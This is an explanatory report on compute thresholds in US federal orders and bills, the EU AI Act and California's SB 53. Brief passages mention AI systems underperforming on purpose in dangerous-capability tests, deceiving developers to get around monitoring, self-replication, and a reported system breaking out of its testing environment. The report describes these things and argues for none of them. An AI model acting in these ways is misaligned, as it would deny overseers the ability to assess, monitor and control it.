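# Compute thresholds for frontier AI reporting in the United States, the European Union and California

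## What is training compute, and why do laws count it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can competently do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, puts duties on developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations.

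### Operations, totals and speeds

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running data through them, measuring how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. All of this is done by adding and multiplying. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, described it to the Associated Press as "just multiplying big tables of numbers together".

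One such addition or multiplication is an operation. Computers mostly train models with floating-point numbers, which are stored as a few digits plus an exponent that places the decimal point, so the operations are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The 2023 order counted "integer or floating-point" operations, while the EU Act counts only floating-point ones. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler advised the EU to use the broader wording because the kind of arithmetic used in training may change.

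FLOP counts a total. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. People mix the two up constantly. The Associated Press story with the Aguirre interview, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gives the federal threshold as 10^26 operations per second, and so does CIO Dive. No computer comes anywhere near that speed. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler work out that a week at that speed adds up to 1.9 × 10^20 operations. (The 2023 order did also contain a separate reporting line for large computing clusters, and that one was a speed.)

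The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred septillion. Some texts write it 1e26. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, so the American thresholds of 10^26 are ten times as high as the European threshold of 10^25.

### Estimating a training run

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text its developer trained it on can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

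training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that developers split text into. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

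Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American ones. The European Commission appears to use the same arithmetic. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22, the figure the rule of thumb gives.

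The other way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run and the useful operations each performs per second. The useful rate is below the rated speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a well-run project may get 40 per cent of the rated speed. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 30,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 per second. They would pass 10^25 operations in under ten days and reach 10^26 in about 8.3 million seconds, or a little over three months.

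*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that renting the chips for a training run costs about $10 million at 10^25 operations and $104 million at 10^26. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he is part of the industry being regulated. His estimate assumes Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, a lower-precision number format that doubles the speed assumed above, and an extra 50% for bugs and failed runs. It leaves out the significant costs of staff and earlier experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, but at Clark's rates, renting the chips for its training run, estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would cost only about $21 million.

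Both routes leave open which operations belong in the total. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of text, then improve it by fine-tuning and other post-training methods. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and that it was often done many times over by people other than the original developer. The EU Act's recitals instead count everything meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. Later developments have favoured the EU's choice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly a fifth of its compute for post-training. The study also notes that no standard method of measurement existed. The method of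 counting hardly matters for a model at ten times a threshold, but it could decide whether the law applies to one just above or below.

### Scaling laws

Laws count training operations because of a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase compute, with parameters and data growing in suitable proportion, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models on which the larger training runs reach lower loss. A model's abilities also improve as loss falls, but much less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement until the answers are right. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for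 AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matter, such as whether a car crashes. Either way, compute is a fair guide to a model's general level but doesn't reliably predict any single ability, including dangerous ones. Better methods also let developers reach a given level with less compute each year, and whether training compute still shows which models are most capable is now in dispute.

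### The case for a compute trigger

The best argument for counting training compute is probably that a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. A company that books tens of thousands of chips for months knows roughly how many operations they will perform, so it can tell a regulator in advance and protect the model from theft during training.

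A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a test result. Developers can choose among competing benchmarks, train a model towards a particular score, or make it do badly on purpose in a test for dangerous skills. No test can establish that a skill is absent. Compute is a single quantity that a regulator can check in two ways, by the formula and by the hardware, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. A developer can lower the count by training less, but this usually produces a weaker model. There are still ways around the thresholds, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines them but still defends thresholds as an easy, imperfect way to pick out models for attention.

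Because computation costs money, a high threshold exempts universities, start-ups and hobbyists without anyone having to define those groups. According to MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO*, a senior White House official said the 2023 order would not catch systems "trained by graduate students or even professors". The exemption weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

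A compute threshold also shortens the list of models enough for a regulator with a small staff to handle. Properly testing whether a single model could, say, help someone make biological weapons takes specialists, access and time, and no agency could do it for every model on the market.

### A filter, with holes

Heim and Koessler call compute at best a "very crude proxy" for risk, and its main defenders do not claim that it measures danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a threshold should work as an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards a developer must keep. They add that the cruder the measure,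 the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, which must assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats the threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that existing compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the function thresholds can serve. If a threshold only starts an inquiry, they argued, it does not matter much that some large models turn out to be harmless.

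This reply deals well with false alarms but less well with misses, since a model below the threshold never gets the second look. Small models can be dangerous. Researchers who turned a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn towards toxicity got tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, including known chemical agents. The 2023 order partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts thresholds as a useful "pre-screen" but points out another gap, which is that no existing threshold attaches a duty to inference compute, the operations a trained model uses when it answers. How much the misses matter depends on whether the law can cover a model in some other way, and the federal, European and Californian rules differ on this.

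### Report, presumption, definition

The 2023 order used a compute threshold to decide which companies had to report, without labeling the models above it dangerous. A company that trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model, and hand over its safety test results.

The EU uses its threshold as a rebuttable presumption. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the law assumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can contest this by submitting arguments with its notification, and the extra duties no longer apply if the Commission accepts them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact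 are equivalent.

SB 53 uses the number in a definition. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". The law creates no presumption that a developer could rebut. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and that neither state can designate models below it case by case, as the EU can. Of the three uses, a definition depends most on the number being right.

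### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

One would expect a good deal of published reasoning behind figures with this much work to do. There is very little.

GPT-4 is a natural comparison because it was the best-known of the most capable models when officials were drafting the first two rules. OpenAI has never disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but the usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU threshold is half that estimate, and the American thresholds are five times that estimate.

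The White House published no technical justification for the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 order. The available explanation comes from a briefing to reporters, where a senior official said the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation of models, CIO Dive reported. This explains why the threshold was above GPT-4's training compute, but not why it was five times as high. The order treated the figure as provisional and told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions and keep them up to date.

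The EU's threshold fell tenfold late in the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a paper for member states' ambassadors dated 28 November 2023, set the presumption at 10^26, the same figure as in the United States, alongside a second test of 10,000 registered business users. By 7 December the figure was 10^25, according to a compromise text seen by the news site Euractiv and summarised in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The change moved the threshold from well above GPT-4's training compute to just below it. The lawmakers published no reason for the change.

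A few days later the Commission briefed journalists. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reported that officials suggested the aim had been to capture the most capable models of the day, but also said lawmakers had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would be covered. It is hard to see how lawmakers could have aimed for the most capable models without discussing those two. A later Commission Q&A gave the purpose as "to capture the most advanced models", again with no calculation. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research centre in 2025, said only that the threshold was "likely" set with the leading models of the time in mind.

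California's threshold at least has a signed explanation, though it was written for an earlier bill. State senator Scott Wiener proposed 10^26 in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and kept the number in SB 53. In a letter in the summer of 2024 to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the first bill, Wiener called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He argued that developers had already tested the publicly available models for hazardous capabilities, and that the bill would not cover those models. This is a sensible reason to set the threshold above the models of 2024, but it would support 2 × 10^26 equally well.

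## What did the US federal order require at 10^26 operations, and what replaced it?

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required companies above the threshold to report to the government "on an ongoing basis", and required very little else. It gave no official the power to approve or forbid a training run, or to delay a release.

### Who had to report, and what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) put the duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use is a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. To meet the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data, generally by predicting parts of that data without human labels, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy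 or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that refused to discuss nerve agents still met the definition if it could have helped without the refusals.

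Companies had to describe any training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it, physically and digitally, against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and who possessed the model's weights (its parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) and how they protected those weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and explain what they had done to make the model safer.

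The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy or spread itself. This requirement was weak because, at least in that first period, section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had nothing to report on the subject.

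### Numbers in place of a judgement

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on how dangerous the model is, which nobody can judge before training. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary set them, the reporting requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations.

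The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. At Clark's rental prices, that much computation cost roughly $100,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The White House's assurance that the order would not catch professors and graduate students was therefore sound for general models but less so for biological ones. The lower threshold also fits poorly with the definition, because a model that only handles protein sequences is hardly useful in a wide range of contexts and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The threshold was presumably meant to prevail, since the interim conditions applied to any model above it, but the order did not resolve the conflict.

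The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. Under the interim definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

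That takes about 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second each, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 30,000 chips could reach the same total in a little over three months, but it would be well below the reporting threshold. So the government would have learned from the cluster reports where the biggest concentrations of chips were, but not every place where a company could train a reportable model.

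Section 4.2 also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. The interim test was again 10^26 operations, combined with the cluster condition. This requirement rested on the president's emergency economic powers, while the duty on developers had a different and more contested basis.

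### A defence-supply law as the legal basis

The order imposed the duty on developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure American industry can supply the national defence. The act lets the president demand information from companies by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries.

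BIS explained its reasoning in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It said that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know who is building the strongest models and whether it can rely on them. The government needs to know whether the models are secure because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. It also needs the results of dangerous-capability tests to decide whether the defence industry requires investment to counter those dangers.

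The argument works well for an inventory of models and their security. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model can copy itself. The main interest there is surely public safety, and the investment decision looks like a way to fit that interest into a supply law. But the statute defines national defence broadly, to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

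Because the order relied on an existing law, Biden could impose the reporting duty without a vote in Congress, and a successor could end it the same way. The provision BIS used covers only the gathering of information. The Act also forbids publishing what companies submit unless the president finds that keeping it secret would harm the national defence, so the public would not ordinarily have seen the reports.

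### One survey and a proposed rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have made this single survey a quarterly requirement. Each quarter, anyone covered would have had to email BIS if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. For example, a company planning a run for September would have had to include it in the notification due on 15 April. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with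 nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

The rule would have covered anyone located in the United States, as well as American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including the foreign branches of American companies. An American company that trained a model abroad would still have been covered.

In its proposal, BIS kept the 10^26 threshold and clarified how to count operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counted as two operations, in line with industry convention. Training included fine-tuning as well as pre-training. But the trigger was a "training run" above 10^26, and BIS did not explain whether a company should add up successive runs on the same model. A developer who pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used another 2 × 10^25 to improve it would have had to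 report the training only if the runs were added together.

BIS raised the minimum connection speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines sit in one data centre, so neighbouring buildings with fast enough links could apparently count as one cluster. It also specified that the threshold speed of 10^20 operations per second was "without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise a speed twice as high by assuming its use. Excluding it meant that the inflated figure could not put a cluster over the threshold or confuse its owner. BIS left biological models for a separate survey at the old threshold of 10^23 operations.

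The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, and that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. If there had been 15, each would have spent an average of about 330 hours a year, or eight weeks of one person's time. BIS also acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

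Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule never became final. It was still unfinished in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. The order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

### What the companies filed

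The companies' answers are not public. BIS confirmed that it had collected information through the January survey, but its proposal does not name the companies that completed it or give the number of responses. Since hardly any model then in use had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the answers must have been mostly about plans, security and models in development.

The range of zero to 15 companies is also odd. BIS published it more than seven months after sending out the survey, when it should have known roughly how many companies were planning such runs. It may have kept the estimate vague to protect confidential answers, or it may have learned less from the survey than it hoped. Outsiders cannot judge from the published record whether the reports were useful, which is unfortunate because this was the first trial of a federal compute threshold for AI developers.

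### Revocation

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded other Biden orders. His main objection was that the 2023 order burdened innovation.

After the revocation, the Secretary of Commerce was no longer instructed to require reports. The proposed rule had never taken effect, and it now had no instruction to implement, since it defined the people it covered as those subject to section 4.2 of the 2023 order. A further order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all regulations and other actions agencies had taken under the 2023 order.

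Revoking the order ended the federal reporting duty after less than fifteen months but left the Defense Production Act unchanged. A president could use the same provision to survey AI developers again, with 10^26 operations or any other number as the threshold. In its proposal, BIS described only one collection of information from developers, the survey of January 2024.

NIST still had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

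### June 2026: access by cyber capability

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the most capable models. It asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain models for 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' ability in cyber operations, and then to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It does not use a compute threshold to determine which models are covered. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up the tests and the voluntary arrangements.

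This is close to what critics of compute thresholds have asked for, a rule based on what a model can do. For hacking, it is probably a better way to choose models than counting operations, because it could include a small model with unusual skill and exclude a large one without it. But the tests are secret, so outsiders cannot check which models qualify. The tests also require a finished or nearly finished model, so they cannot provide the advance notice that section 4.2 required. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

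The 30-day period is a compromise. According to *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the White House pulled an earlier draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. That draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provided no new funding. However, the administration did require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same briefing. This was a much stronger intervention than anything in section 4.2.

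### The Great American AI Act draft

Two days later, on 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that again used compute as a criterion. They wanted feedback before formally introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

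The draft's rules on AI development use the threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, compares these rules with state laws and finds that most of the mechanisms are the same as in California's SB 53. The important difference in coverage is that the draft would exempt a company that trained a model above the threshold unless its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The draft's definition of large frontier developers, who would have heavier duties, largely matches the state laws. California sets the line at $500 million in annual revenue.

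Every covered developer would publish a report with each new model, describing its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The developer would also report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. Large developers would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report confidentially on risks from their own use of their models, and hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

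Developers would take on these duties in return for a three-year ban on states enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The ban is narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but it would still have applied to SB 53.

The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later put the rules for AI developers in a separate bill.

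### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. One of those Republicans, Erin Houchin, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

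The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would again set the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It would count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer, which resolves a question BIS left open. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of later improvement would therefore be covered. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

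Compute decides only whether a developer is covered at all. How much it owes then depends on money:

| Tier | Size test, with affiliates, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Public report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Published risk framework; yearly outside audit; registration; confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
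| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a federally licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it. The bill drops the draft's revenue floor for the lowest tier, so a start-up with no sales would have to publish reports once it deployed a model above the threshold. But the two higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on training and sold nothing would be exempt from the audits and quarterly summaries, even if its model was the strongest in the world. This seems to me a drafting mistake, because such a laboratory might use its model internally for a long time before selling anything.

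Developers would have to report incidents such as theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. They would also have to report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The bill would require more of developers than section 4.2 of the 2023 order did, but at a later stage. Developers would publish the results of their risk assessments, with redactions, whereas the order had them report to the government in confidence. But none of the routine reports would give the government notice of a training run before it started, and registration covers a company's identity, address, owners and contacts. The bill therefore makes little use of developers' ability to calculate compute in advance.

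It would also give the government a power that the 2023 order did not. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

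The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws this clause targets and does not mention a three-year limit like the one in the June draft.

Neither text had become law by early December 2026. The June draft was only a document for comment. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

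### The White House Accord

While the bill waited, the White House made a deal directly with the companies. On 29 September 2026 it published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI.

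The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

It set no dates at first. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors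 to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord uses no compute threshold, because it applies only to companies that signed it. It covers Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so it would not cover them however many operations they used to train a model.

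## What does the EU presume about a model trained with more than 10^25 operations?

The EU presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities". Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model with those capabilities poses systemic risk. Its provider (usually the company that developed it) must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties apply to every provider whose model reaches the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect them.

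### A lower line at 10^23 operations

A provider first has to know whether its model is general-purpose. Article 3 of the Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. These are hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

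The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, a size that the Act's recitals mention. It supported the choice with calculations for eight unnamed models, which also show why it counts operations instead of parameters. One model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 operations because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another is more than six times as large but falls below the threshold because its developer used a tenth as many tokens.

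The line is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it does only one job. The same goes for models that play chess or forecast the weather. An exceptionally versatile model below the line still counts as general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

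Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model reaches the market when its provider first supplies it commercially in the EU, whether paid or free, as a download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot. The Commission considers that a company's internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The research exception became a serious problem in 2026, when models attacked outside organisations during their developers' own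 tests.

### High-impact capabilities

Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares a model with other models and does not set a level of danger. Danger is part of the definition of systemic risk, which is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the risk must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model.

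The European Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold does not rise with it. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25 operations. The Commission is reviewing the figure and can change it by delegated act, a measure that amends specified parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. While the figure stays the same, the presumption can cover models that fall short of the standard. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, for example, would be far behind the best models today, but the presumption would still apply and its provider would have to rebut it.

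Article 51 also allows high-impact capabilities to be identified directly, using benchmarks and other technical tools that the Commission would specify by delegated act. The Commission had not adopted such an act when it issued the guidelines, so compute was the only automatic trigger apart from a related rule for modified models.

### Which operations count

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then work through the difficult cases:

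| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer threw away |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one or started from | Yes |
| Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible | No |
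| Evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discarded | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Training a stronger model from which the new one learns by distillation | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count toward the total, since the developer needed all of them to find the ten. All operations count equally, whatever number format the chips use, so switching to a faster, less precise format doesn't lower the total.

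The exclusion for distillation is the most generous. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose training the stronger model took 10^26 operations, generating its outputs took another 2 × 10^24, and training the smaller model took 3 × 10^24. Only the last two figures count towards the smaller model's total. That total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although much of the model's ability comes from a training run that used ten times the threshold. The exclusion is practical because a developer may not know how much computation went into someone else's model. But it also applies when a company distils its own model and knows the figure.

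Later training by the same provider counts toward the threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. A company that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it has crossed the threshold.

### Notification within two weeks

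A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more because a large developer can pass 10^25 operations in under ten days. If it could wait until it met the threshold and then take two weeks to notify, it might be well past the threshold before the Commission knew. The guidelines therefore tell providers to estimate the total number of operations before the large pre-training run starts.

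The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A provider that estimates its total at 8.0 × 10^24, and so does not notify, could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. It must keep tracking its computation throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if it finds that the total exceeds the threshold.

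The Commission gets the kind of advance notice that section 4.2 of the 2023 US order was meant to provide, but with much less in it: the amount of computation and the method of estimating it. The Commission receives information about security and testing under the other duties.

### Contesting the presumption

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question.

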